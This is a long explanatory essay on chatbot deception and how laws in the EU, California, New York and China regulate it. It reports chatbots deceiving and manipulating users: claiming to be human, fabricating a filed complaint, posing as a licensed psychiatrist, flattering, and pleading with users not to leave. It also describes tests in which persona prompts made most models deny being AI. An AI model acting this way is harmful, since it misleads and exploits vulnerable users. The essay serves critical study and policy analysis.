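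Narwane and colleagues' own main example also shows people assigning responsibility without a theory of banal deception. They present *Raine v. OpenAI*, the lawsuit over the suicide of teenager Adam Raine, as a case of banal harm because the chatbot's designers aimed to make it agreeable and engaging, not cruel. His parents still held OpenAI responsible and sued it.

### Would using the word stop the harm?

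A bot that pretends to be a person is the standard example of a deceptive machine, so people have always called this deception. Even so, many chatbots in the UK institute's tests failed to admit they were chatbots.

Sycophancy is a similar case. It has a name, researchers often measure it, and companies say they want less of it, but it persists because users approve of sycophantic answers.

People at Meta had clearly thought about chatbots deceiving users, since the company's own rules left them free to claim to be real people. A better vocabulary for discussing deception would have changed little unless it had also changed what Meta wanted its chatbots to do.

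Babel and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their framework assumes that designers mean well, which they concede isn't true of every business that depends on revenue, so they also call for legislation. A company that profits from an illusion has little reason to stop just because academics have classified it, but it has more reason if the classification leads to fines, lawsuits or lost customers. Naming the practice probably helps bring about those consequences, since a legislature can't ban a practice that it can't describe.

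### Does a wide definition weaken the charge?

If films and music files count as deceptive, a company accused of running a deceptive chatbot can reply that widely accepted products deceive people too. Natale anticipates the objection that his definition makes deception indistinguishable from normal perception. He replies that deception covers a spectrum, and that studying its less obvious forms helps people understand fraud.

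This account is more useful to a historian than to a regulator, who has to decide which chatbots to restrict and so needs to know where on the spectrum to draw a line. Natale says that whether a case is acceptable depends on its outcome, not on whether it involves deception. If so, calling a chatbot deceptive no longer implies that anything is wrong, and a regulator might as well talk directly about harm.

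In a survey of ChatGPT users by Zhan, Xu and colleagues, the most common complaint was over-simplified answers. Narwane and colleagues cite that result as evidence of how models take advantage of people's readiness to believe what they hear. Grouping an answer that is merely short with an invented source dilutes the category of deception and makes the invented source seem less serious.

Defining deception to require a false belief would exclude most of the harmless cases. A cinema audience doesn't believe the actors are in the room, and a woman on a Zoom call knows her sister is in another city. But someone who thinks a chatbot spent the afternoon missing her has a false belief.

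Natale would object that belief isn't always so definite, and he is right about the influencer's followers. One test in such cases is whether plain information would change what people do. Suppose a follower buys a face cream without knowing that the company paid for the recommendation. If she wouldn't have bought it had she known, we can reasonably say she was misled, even if she understands how influencers work in general. If she would have bought it anyway, the illusion of friendship made little difference to the purchase.

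### Do users share the blame?

Narwane and colleagues describe banal deception as "co-produced" by the model's training and the user's projection. In their account, the user imagines a personality that the fluent machine lacks, then behaves in ways that keep the conversation and the illusion going. *Deceptive AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and Sarkadi, 2023) had earlier described three layers: a chatbot that makes statements without knowing whether they are true, a company that exaggerates the chatbot's abilities, and users who persuade themselves that the chatbot thinks as they do.

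This is a fair description of how the illusion arises, but it becomes risky when it turns into a claim about responsibility. Narwane and colleagues admit that calling users complicit may seem harsh. They want to help, since people who contribute to an illusion may be able to stop. But they also write of users asserting "individual responsibility", and they discuss a sixteen-year-old's death in terms of people becoming active participants in their own deception. They add that children are less able to resist, but a company's lawyers could still use the point about active participation to argue that the user was responsible.

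People can contribute to a deception without being to blame for it. Fraud depends on the victim's trust, but courts don't usually punish the victim for trusting. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that people have much choice about seeing human traits in a machine that appears to need them. They hold manufacturers and marketers at least partly responsible, even when users are willing collaborators. Natale's own account supports this view, because he insists that designers work to produce the effect.

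Advice to withdraw from the illusion also suits some people much better than others. An office worker who notices that a chatbot praises every draft can learn to discount the praise. Thongbue Wongbandue questioned whether the Big sis Billie chatbot was real, and it replied that it was.

Narwane and colleagues also suggest that auditors follow conversations over long periods instead of examining screenshots, so they can notice growing dependence before it does irreversible harm. That seems more promising than asking people to monitor their own gullibility.

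### What would confirm that the taboo causes harm?

The evidence so far shows that some researchers avoided the word "deception" and that some chatbots harm people. It doesn't show that avoiding the word helped cause the harm. To establish that, someone would have to vary how people classify an illusion while keeping the commercial incentives the same.

*Deception at Scale* (2025) offers a small hint of what such a test might find. It examined deceptive designs in parts of online shops that language models had written. Several kinds of instruction reduced the number of these designs, including one that explicitly defined deceptive design. The most effective kind instead appealed to human values, such as protecting users' privacy, and cut the frequency by 15.3 percentage points. Spelling out a standard evidently helps language models, but they have no sales targets, so human designers might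 respond differently.

A better experiment would ask teams of designers to build a companion chatbot from the same brief. Half of the teams, chosen at random, would receive guidance that classed unsupported claims of feeling as deception. The others would receive equally long guidance that called the same claims "personality". Researchers would then count how often each chatbot said it loved or missed its users, and test what those users came to believe. Repeating the experiment with a bonus for teams whose chatbots held longer conversations would show whether the classification still mattered when designers had a financial incentive.

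Regulators could run a simpler test by adding a box for "the chatbot led me to believe that it cared about me" to some complaint forms and letting people describe the problem themselves on the others. If the forms with the box drew many more complaints of this kind, that would suggest people had lacked a way to report the experience. It would not show how much harm they had suffered, and some might tick the box only because it was there.

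Company records could be more informative, because they can show what designers knew. If emails showed that the team behind a harmful chatbot never considered whether users might believe its declarations of love, the taboo argument would be much stronger. More documents like Meta's rulebook would weaken the argument.

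## Does telling people that they are talking to a machine protect them?

Lawmakers have mostly responded to deceptive chatbots by requiring the chatbot, or the company running it, to tell users that they are talking to a machine. This identity disclosure costs companies little, but whether it protects anyone depends on exactly what the laws make companies say and what people do once they know.

### The European rule

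Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied to chatbots since 2 August 2026. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 50*, a chatbot's provider must design it so that people learn, clearly and by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with AI. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name.

No notice is necessary if it would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" that they are talking to a machine. Systems that the law authorises for investigating crime, such as an AI undercover agent, are also exempt, but this exemption doesn't cover a chatbot that the public uses to report crimes.

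In non-binding guidelines from July 2026, the European Commission interprets the "obvious" exception as covering only cases that leave almost no doubt. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot does not. Providers also can't rely on the exception for a chatbot open to the general public if it might be less obvious to children or elderly people that they are talking to a machine, so most consumer chatbots don't qualify.

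Under the guidelines, it also isn't enough to call the chatbot an "assistant", mention AI in the terms and conditions, or announce that "services on this website use AI". One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, including companion chatbots, health advice and complaint handling. A chatbot must also identify itself as a machine whenever a user asks what it is or seems confused about it. Big sis Billie, the Meta persona that told Thongbue Wongbandue it was real, would fail that requirement even if its opening warning had stayed on the screen.

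Under the guidelines, AI agents that make bookings or negotiate for someone must disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for, so a call like the one Google's Duplex made to a hair salon would now have to begin with that disclosure. This requirement may be open to challenge, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* points out that Article 50 covers systems *intended* to interact with people, while the guidelines cover agents merely *capable* of it.

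Article 50 doesn't apply when a person sends the messages and uses AI only to help write them. It therefore wouldn't cover most of the romance-scam workers who told researchers they used ChatGPT, though people running a fraud would be unlikely to obey it anyway.

The EU amended the AI Act just before Article 50 took effect. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. It did not change the chatbot rule, and the only paragraph of Article 50 it amended concerns codes of practice for marking AI-generated content. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* describes a grace period until 2 December 2026, but only for machine-readable marks on the output of older systems.

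### California and New York

California's BOT Act, in force since July 2019, is much narrower than its reputation suggests. *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot online with intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity, but only if the purpose is to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication in order to make a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who discloses the bot is not liable under this section. Cooley's *California Regulates Online Bots* notes that the Act contains no general duty to disclose. Using a bot to pose as a human just to make friends doesn't violate it, and a prosecutor has to prove intent even when there is a sale.

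The California Legislature's newer law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), covers companion chatbots and applies regardless of intent. The operator must clearly notify users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose this and, at least every three hours, remind the user to take a break and repeat that the chatbot isn't human.

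The New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) requires the operator of an AI companion to tell every user, including adults, that they are not communicating with a human. Davis Polk's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* explains that the law covers systems that simulate a relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters.

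| Law | Who gets a notice | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Anyone dealing directly with an AI system, unless its nature is obvious | By the first interaction | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California BOT Act | No general duty, but disclosure protects a bot's user from liability over sales and votes | No set time | None in the section itself |
| California SB 243 | Companion users, if a reasonable person would be misled; all known minors | No set time for adults; every three hours for known minors | Injured users can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more |
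| New York companion law | All users of AI companions | At the start (once a day is enough) and every three hours | Up to $15,000 a day |

Under California's test, the operator of an app advertised as an AI girlfriend may owe adult users no notice, because they have no reason to think the chatbot is human. An earlier draft of SB 243, which LegiPlex shows alongside later versions, would have required notices at the start and every three hours for adults as well as minors.

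The three-hour reminder probably reaches few people, since OpenAI's figures suggest that sessions of that length are rare among teenagers. Someone who talks to a companion for ten minutes every evening would never see it. In New York the same person would see the opening notice 365 times a year and would presumably soon stop reading it, which the Commission calls "banner blindness".

Neither companion law would cover Marcus, the bank chatbot with a human name, because both exempt bots used only for customer service. The BOT Act wouldn't either, because it applies only to sales and elections, and Marcus was handling a complaint about a double payment. This is a large gap in the American laws, since customer service is where people most often report being unsure whether they are talking to a machine. In Europe, Marcus would have to say that it was an AI.

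### Lawsuits have relied on other laws

New York's attorney general can seek penalties under the companion law, but Fenwick's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* notes that the law gives users no explicit right to sue. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* says any fines will fund suicide prevention. Article 50 had applied for only four months by early December 2026, and national authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing it. The Commission's AI Office enforces it for some chatbots, including those whose provider also built the underlying model.

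The prominent American cases rest on broader laws. In January 2026, Kentucky sued Character.AI under state consumer protection and data protection acts, among others. Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky AG’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of exploiting children's inability to tell real friends from artificial ones and seeks $2,000 per count. Character.AI said it was reviewing the allegations and had already barred US users under 18 from open-ended chats. In October, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

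A state that thinks Character.AI harmed children despite its disclaimers needs a law that covers more than labeling, which is likely one reason for using these laws.

### Why a company might prefer silence

Disclosure can reduce a company's sales. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues tested sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. When a chatbot made the calls without identifying itself, it sold as much as the company's proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. When it said at the start that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers were curter with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was the same program.

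The customers' false belief clearly mattered, since correcting it changed what most would-be buyers did. But the fall in purchases also reflects prejudice against machines, because the chatbot was as good at the job as an experienced salesperson.

The 80% figure is a poor guide to what would happen now, because the experiment predates modern chatbots and the effect was weaker among customers who had used AI before, a group that is now much larger. The effect was also weaker when the disclosure came later in the call, which gives companies a reason to delay it until the customer has mostly decided. Article 50 forbids that delay, but the BOT Act doesn't address it.

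Later research found that disclosure can sometimes benefit the company. In *Trust me, I'm a bot* (2022), Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt found that disclosure lowered customers' trust when the service was important to them, which made them less likely to stay with the company. But when the chatbot failed to solve the problem, disclosure made customers more likely to stay, perhaps because they expect less of a machine. A bank whose chatbot often fails might therefore keep more customers by telling them they are talking to a machine.

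### Do labels make people harder to persuade?

A machine label seems to weaken written arguments much less than sales calls. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved people's views by nearly ten percentage points on average. More than nine in ten participants believed the label they saw, but the labels did not significantly affect how much their views changed.

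This doesn't necessarily mean the label failed, because good reasons for paying student athletes are still good reasons when a machine writes them. The result is more worrying for misleading messages, because it suggests that a label won't prompt readers to check them more carefully. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on flattering advice suggest the same, since an AI label didn't weaken the advice's influence.

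Labels may even backfire in some settings by increasing people's trust in AI. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) refers to growing evidence of this effect. It is plausible because a company that volunteers the information looks honest, and some people think of machines as impartial. But labels lowered trust in both the sales calls and Cheng and colleagues' experiments, so the effect isn't universal.

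Labels also don't convince everyone. Krook cites an experiment by Shi and colleagues (2020) in which some people still took a chatbot for a human after the researchers had explicitly labelled it. The chatbot asked for donations to charity, and how much people gave depended on what they thought it was.

### What a label can correct

Disclosure works best against deception about identity. If someone receives a clear notice and believes it, she no longer thinks that Marcus is an employee. She can then ask to speak to a person, keep her own record of the conversation, or decide not to mention her divorce.

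Telling people that they are talking to a machine does little to protect them from deception about its inner states, because they usually know already that it is a machine. Most participants in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' experiment rated GPT-4o as conscious despite knowing that it was a chatbot. Krook mentions Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who concluded in 2022 that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. A notice that LaMDA was software would not have protected Lemoine, because he already knew. Google's defence in the *Gavalas* lawsuit, that Gemini said it was an AI, has the same weakness.

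Legislators have started to address such claims, though only for children. California's SB 1119, signed in September 2026, requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from telling a child that they are "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human", according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Companies must also prevent expressions of romantic interest and excessive flattery. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* reports that prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

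SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special rules for minors, apparently from January 2027, but its own notices and limits on what chatbots may tell children don't start until July. That seems to leave California for six months without the three-hour reminder for children or any replacement for it.

New York passed a similar law in October 2026. From January it will bar companion chatbots from suggesting to under-18s that the chatbot is a real person with emotions or has an actual relationship with them. Sheppard's *New York Takes A.I.(m) At AI Chatbots That Interact With Kids* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $25,000 per violation. Justine Gluck of the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that parts of the law are so broad that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, the law might or might not prohibit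 a chatbot from saying "I'm glad you came back".

Labelling a chatbot as a machine doesn't correct its false claims, such as Marcus's claim to have filed a complaint. PhillyVoice's *An AI chatbot posed as a licensed mental health provider* (2026) reports that Character.AI warns users on its site to treat what its characters write as fiction, but that general warning didn't show that the chatbot psychiatrist's licence number was invalid. The Commission hopes that notices will discourage people from relying too heavily on AI. They may help a little, but ChatGPT's users already know it's a machine, and many still rely on answers they haven't checked.

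### Reminders and lonely people

People who use a chatbot for comfort may find it less comforting when they learn or remember that it is a machine. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine experiments in which 6,282 people received AI-written replies about their emotional experiences. They found the replies more empathetic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. So part of the comfort depends on who people think is replying, although a well-phrased reply can still help someone who knows it came from a machine.

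This gives companies that sell companionship another reason to keep labels small. It also creates a difficulty for lawmakers, because an honest label may take away some comfort from people who have little of it. Still, most of these users knew they were choosing an AI companion, and they get whatever comfort a labelled machine can provide. Someone who believed they were talking to a person would lose more comfort from the label, but could also be harmed most by the deception.

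Repeated reminders are harder to defend. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo (2026), in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*, argue that many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip. Reminding them of this could encourage them to confide more. It could also be painful for isolated people whose closest companion is a chatbot.

That argument is about what reminders might do, and it doesn't measure the effect of New York's notices. Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial doesn't settle the question either, because it didn't compare people who got reminders with people who didn't. New York could test this fairly easily by having operators show randomly chosen users different notices, such as "this is not a human" or "you have been here for three hours, is there someone you could call?" California's reminder for minors already includes a suggestion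 to take a break, which seems more useful to a lonely teenager than being told she is talking to a machine, which she already knows.

### Making the model answer truthfully

All these laws rely on a company to display a notice, and a fraudster can leave it out. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) proposes building disclosure into the language model itself, so that it says it is an AI whenever a user directly asks, whatever role the deploying company has given it. The proposal, which comes mainly from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, is meant to supplement labels, not replace them.

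It would also work on the telephone, where there is no screen to put a label on, and it would reduce companies' temptation to make the label faint. Gausen and colleagues show that the notices on Claude and Character.AI were in small type in January 2026. They suggest the companies may have done this deliberately, to meet the requirement without spoiling the experience for users who want to be immersed.

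Researchers tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's V3. They asked each model 20 versions of the question, such as "Are you a human?", under 35 system prompts, ten times each, for 7,000 tests per model. Evasive answers counted as failures. For GPT-4o and a model from the voice company Hume, they also asked the questions aloud in six synthetic voices, for 42,000 spoken tests.

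| System prompt | Text answers that disclosed |
|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant" | Close to 100% for most models, much lower for Hume's |
| A persona, such as a 20-year-old called Jane | Under 50% for most models |
| A persona, plus an order never to break character | Lower still |
| A persona, plus an order never to admit being an AI | Under 1.5% for every model |

The institute's later *REALITYTEST* study, which included newer models, found a similar fall in disclosure when it added roles and instructions to conceal that the model was an AI. GPT-4o disclosed more often in speech than in text, so a developer can't assume that results from one format apply to the other. Each test was a single question and answer in English.

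Gausen and colleagues also tried the easy remedy of adding "Always disclose you are AI when asked" to the start of the system prompt. When the same prompt also ordered the model to conceal that it was an AI, disclosure stayed below 25%. They suggest changing the training, for instance by rewarding honest answers about identity or teaching the model that a deployer may change its style and expertise but may not stop it from disclosing that it is an AI when asked. A separate filter could also detect the question and replace a false answer. Developers already use such methods to stop models from producing dangerous material, so the proposal is technically realistic, though none of the methods is completely reliable.

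Fiction is the main difficulty, because people who enjoy role-play don't want their companion to keep announcing that it is software. Gausen and colleagues therefore separate questions about identity from questions about a role. A chatbot must answer "Are you a human?" truthfully, but it may answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" or "Are you a woman?", because a machine can play those parts.

This protects most role-play, with only brief interruptions. If a user is writing a detective story and one character asks another whether he is human, the chatbot would break the scene for one line, and the user could carry on. That seems reasonable, since the chatbot can't tell a novelist from someone who has begun to wonder whether they are talking to a person.

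Other questions are harder to sort. Wongbandue asked Big sis Billie whether it was real, which could mean "Are you human?", "Is this account genuine?" or "Do you mean what you say?" A model trained only on questions containing the word "human" might miss this one, so the training would also have to cover the vaguer ways confused people ask. Even then, the rule would not stop a chatbot from admitting that it was an AI and then telling a lonely man that it was his girlfriend and loved him.

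The rule also doesn't protect people who don't ask, and direct questions were uncommon in *REALITYTEST*. A parent who hears a clone of their daughter's voice saying she has been kidnapped is unlikely to ask whether it is an AI. Gausen and colleagues acknowledge this and hope that public campaigns would teach people to ask. They considered a universal safe phrase, such as "AI alert", but rejected it because many people would never learn it and attackers could train a model to ignore those exact words.

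If nearly every chatbot answered honestly when asked if it was a machine, people would reasonably start to believe one that said it was human. Criminals could then exploit that trust by retraining a model whose weights anyone can download so that it lies. Gausen and colleagues reply that this would at least require some technical effort, whereas at present one sentence in the system prompt is enough. Public campaigns would therefore still have to warn people not to trust a chatbot that denies being a machine.

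European law partly matches this proposal. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a finished chatbot should identify itself when asked. The guidelines also encourage companies that supply only the underlying model to build in measures of this kind, but Article 50 doesn't require them to.

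## What other limits have been proposed, and what speaks against them?

A chatbot that truthfully says it is an AI can still tell a lonely man that it loves him, or tell a bank customer that her complaint is on file when it isn't. Several proposals therefore go beyond requiring that disclosure. Some would restrict how companies design chatbots or what chatbots may claim. Others would make companies test their products, or pay for the damage when people rely on something false a chatbot said.

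### Putting deceptive chatbots in a stricter class

Park and colleagues want regulators to treat any AI system capable of deception as high-risk by default, or to ban it. Developers of high-risk systems would have to test them regularly for deception, before and after release, and give regulators technical documents in advance. The systems would log their own output, and users would see a warning on anything that might be deceptive. Developers would also have to postpone release until reliable tests showed that a system was trustworthy.

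The logs would help the bank customer most, because an inspector could use them to find false confirmations.

The phrase "capable of deception" would cover nearly every chatbot, including one that suggests recipes, because any language model that can write a crime novel can write a convincing lie. Park and colleagues would probably accept that, since they want oversight even of game-playing programs such as CICERO, whose underlying techniques can spread to other products. That is a decent reason to watch the research, but a weak reason to require the same paperwork for a recipe chatbot as for a credit-scoring system.

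It is also unclear what would count as a "reliable test". Park and colleagues describe existing methods as preliminary. One method looks for inconsistent answers, but a deceptive system can be consistent, and training a model to pass the check might only make its deception more consistent. Another examines the model's internal calculations for signs that it represents a sentence as false while writing it, and researchers have disagreed about how well this works. A law that required proof of trustworthiness before release might therefore demand something nobody can supply. Regulators could still require logs now and leave lie-detection tests for later.

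The EU has not adopted this proposal, and most chatbots remain in the AI Act's limited-risk class. Krook also considers making only therapeutic chatbots high-risk, but thinks this change is unlikely soon because the Act is so new.

Some therapeutic chatbots could already face strict rules as medical devices. A company that sells software for diagnosing or treating patients in the EU must back it with a clinical evaluation, and Krook notes that such a chatbot would also count as high-risk under the AI Act. But whether these rules apply depends on what the manufacturer intends the software to do. Replika's terms describe a product for improving mood and emotional well-being, and add that the company is not a healthcare or medical device provider. Krook concludes that such disclaimers are enough to avoid the medical rules, even though many customers use Replika for their mental health.

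A high-risk class based on a product's foreseeable use would close that gap. But because clinical evidence is expensive, such a class could also deprive people who can't afford a therapist of cheap support. That support can also be harmful. Krook mentions a chatbot that gave weight-loss advice to a user with an eating disorder.

### Europe's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act already bans some deceptive systems outright, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban applies if four conditions hold:

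1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. These have the aim or effect of appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
3. Someone makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

Under the Act's introductory notes, a company need not have intended the harm, although the word "purposefully" seems to bring back the problem of intent. Krook reads the notes as setting a test of whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

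The fourth condition is harder to meet. Krook applies it to a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with Eliza, a chatbot on the app Chai. The chatbot had told him they would live together in heaven. His widow believes he would still be alive if he hadn't talked to it. But he was already in despair, so a regulator would struggle to show that the chatbot caused his death, and Krook points out that the company had nothing to gain from his death.

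A limit based on significant harm is even harder to apply when the harm builds up slowly. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, a teasing goodbye kept people in the chat for 82 seconds longer than a neutral one. If it worked every evening for a year, which it probably wouldn't, the user would lose a little over eight hours. Losing 82 seconds isn't significant harm by any sensible definition, and losing eight hours may not be either, although the user may also have stopped phoning a friend during that year.

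The Act allows for this in principle, since its notes state that significant harm can accumulate over time. But it would be hard to prove, because someone would have to show that months of conversation changed a particular decision, without knowing how the same person would have lived without the chatbot. Krook is encouraged by the case of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old whose death a coroner attributed partly to the negative effects of online content. The case shows that an official can attribute harm to accumulated material, but a British coroner's finding doesn't bind EU courts.

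Lowering the threshold would make cases easier to prove, but it could also ban much ordinary advertising. European consumer law partly avoids this problem by prohibiting practices that distort an average consumer's commercial decisions, without requiring proof of significant harm. Krook cites the experience of the legal scholar Claire Boine. Replika sent her a blurred sexual image, then encouraged her to subscribe. When she tried to delete the app, it wrote, "No you can't leave me. I won't allow you to leave me".

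Consumer law suits the blurred image well, because the image was used to sell a subscription. The law gives extra protection to people who are vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, but Krook worries about lonely adults who fit none of these categories. He also sees some use in data protection law, because a chatbot needs personal data to seem close to someone. Italy's data regulator blocked Replika from using Italians' data in February 2023, mainly out of concern for children.

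### Making chatbots less like people

Regulators could remove the features that make chatbots seem human rather than wait for harm. *Chatbots Are Not People*, a 2023 report from the American consumer group Public Citizen, lists such features, including first-person pronouns, human voices and faces, an "um" before an answer, emoji, opinions and made-up stories about the chatbot's life. The report argues that companies can remove these features because they added them in the first place.

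Public Citizen makes ten recommendations. It would ban the use of "counterfeit humans" in online and offline shopping, and restrict human-like avatars, pronouns and expressions of emotion elsewhere. Companies could not use data about someone's grief or depression to keep them talking, and would have to report how much time people spend with their chatbots. Chatbots sold as entertainment could not make health claims.

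The philosopher Evan Selinger proposes in *The Precautionary Approach to AI*, on the Blog of the APA, that a chatbot should have only the human-like qualities it needs to do its job. A developer who wanted more would have to give a credible account of the benefits and risks. Selinger doesn't want ChatGPT to be cold or unpleasant, but he objects to it claiming to be a friend. ChatGPT once told him that it couldn't be anyone's friend, but when he asked one of its preloaded voices two years later whether they were friends, it replied, "Of course we are!"

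These proposals would probably do more than a label to prevent false beliefs about feelings, but their effect depends on which features they remove. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' experiment, giving a chatbot a name, an emoji and a chatty style didn't make people significantly more likely to call it conscious. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with a chatbot that was warm and claimed to have experiences did shift people's beliefs. A ban on names and emoji could therefore leave the more important cause, warmth and claimed experiences, in place.

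Some human-like phrases are also useful. Public Citizen lists "I think" among the risky ones because it suggests that somebody holds the opinion, but it also signals that the answer may be wrong. A chatbot that says "The last ferry leaves at 6.40" instead of "I think the last ferry leaves at 6.40" is less human-like but more misleading.

There is no agreed measure of how human-like a chatbot is, so a legal limit is hard to write. Babel and colleagues' levels of human-likeness are a start, but they are based on what a machine claims. A regulator would also want to know what users come to believe, which requires a study like Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial. Selinger's approach avoids setting a number, but somebody still has to decide which justifications are credible.

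People would also lose a pleasure, since many enjoy a chatbot with a personality and some find comfort in it. The month-long trials found little lasting benefit from that comfort, so switching to a plainer chatbot might not hurt users' health much. But adults don't usually have to prove that what they enjoy is good for them.

Lovers of fiction have a similar complaint. Selinger replies that a film has clear boundaries. The audience knows the monster can't attack, everyone sees the same story, and the story ends. But a chatbot adapts to each user, seems to know them, and never has to stop.

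That difference is real, but tabletop role-playing games share most of those features. A game master improvises the story, fits it to the players and may continue it for years. The players are safe from deception because any of them can step out of the story, ask a serious question and get a serious answer. This suggests that a chatbot could stay in character as long as users have a reliable way out of the fiction. Thongbue Wongbandue was looking for a way out when he asked the chatbot Big sis Billie whether it was real.

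Free expression is a more serious obstacle in the United States, where a law against a chatbot saying "I love you" would restrict speech because of its content. In May 2025 the judge in *Garcia v. Character.AI* declined, at an early stage of the case, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed that ruling. A state could reply that the US Constitution doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. That argument is strong when a chatbot is selling subscriptions but weaker when it is playing a lover in a story the user asked for.

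### China's rules for companion chatbots

China has gone further than any proposal for voluntary restraint. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports that rules from five government agencies came into force on 15 July 2026. The rules cover services that both imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, which avoids the need to measure how human-like a service is.

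Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the duties article by article. Companies may not flatter users excessively, make them emotionally dependent, damage their real relationships or use emotional manipulation to push them into unreasonable decisions. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and not try to keep them talking. That would rule out the pleas to stay that De Freitas and colleagues counted when users said goodbye.

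Children are not allowed to have virtual partners or relatives, and those under 14 need a guardian's consent for other emotional services. Companies must tell all users that they are dealing with AI. If a user shows signs of dependence or addiction, the company must repeat this in a pop-up and show a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. If a user's life seems to be in danger, the company must intervene and notify a guardian or emergency contact.

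A company must also send the authorities a safety assessment before launch, and another when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that it has done so. The fines are tiny by European standards, at no more than 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when a violation harms someone's health. The power to suspend a service or remove it from app stores is probably a much greater threat.

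The rules exclude customer service, general question-answering and work assistants that offer no continuing emotional interaction, so they would not cover Marcus, the bank chatbot. ChatGPT-style assistants are harder to place, since many people use the same product for both work and comfort.

Dong and Wang (2026), legal scholars at Xiamen University, criticised the rules for leaving it unclear which companies they regulate and for sorting vulnerable users too crudely. They would add a person's mental condition to the factors that trigger special protection. That makes sense, because a 35-year-old with a delusion may need more help than a healthy 75-year-old. But companies would then have to find out who is mentally ill, which many users would hate. The final text, which appeared after Dong and Wang submitted their article, partly addresses their first complaint by listing excluded services.

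Cost is another objection. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, warned that the draft could impose significant new burdens on companies. Large companies can bear these burdens more easily than small ones, so the rules may leave users with fewer companions to choose from.

The same article that prohibits inducing dependence also prohibits content that violates "socialist core values" or promotes "historical nihilism", Chinese officials' term for unwelcome accounts of the Communist Party's past. A company has to build one filtering system to satisfy both prohibitions. A democracy could copy the rule on goodbyes without the censorship, but the combination shows why people worry about giving a government power over what chatbots say.

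Xin (2026) compares Chinese and American policy in *价值嵌入与程序防御*. Xin argues that American law treats people as able to choose their own relationships with machines and intervenes in extreme cases such as suicide, while China's draft treated users as vulnerable and aimed to build values into the design. The difference has since narrowed for children, because California and New York both passed laws in autumn 2026 against chatbots claiming to have feelings when they talk to children.

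### Banning false credentials

California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, is much narrower. The state already prohibited people from posing as licensed health professionals. The new law applies that prohibition to companies whose AI systems use titles, letters or phrases implying that a licensed person is providing the care. Each use counts as a separate violation, and the boards that license doctors and other health workers can enforce the law.

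An investigator can check compliance by reading a transcript, without having to establish what the user believed, what the company intended or whether anyone fell ill. Pennsylvania's case over the chatbot psychiatrist shows that older licensing laws can sometimes serve the same purpose, but a law that names AI leaves less room to argue about whether software can practise medicine.

This limit would not stop a chatbot from telling someone to give up their medication, as long as it didn't call itself a doctor. Illinois addressed this in August 2025 by prohibiting AI from providing therapy, with fines of up to $10,000. The ban protects people from bad therapy, but it may also stop someone from getting help at three in the morning, when no therapist is available.

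Role-play is a problem here too, because a story may include a doctor. The line Gausen and colleagues draw for questions about identity could also work for credentials. A chatbot playing a surgeon may say it is one, but if the user asks whether it has a licence in Pennsylvania, it should stop role-playing and say no.

### A standard of truthfulness for machines

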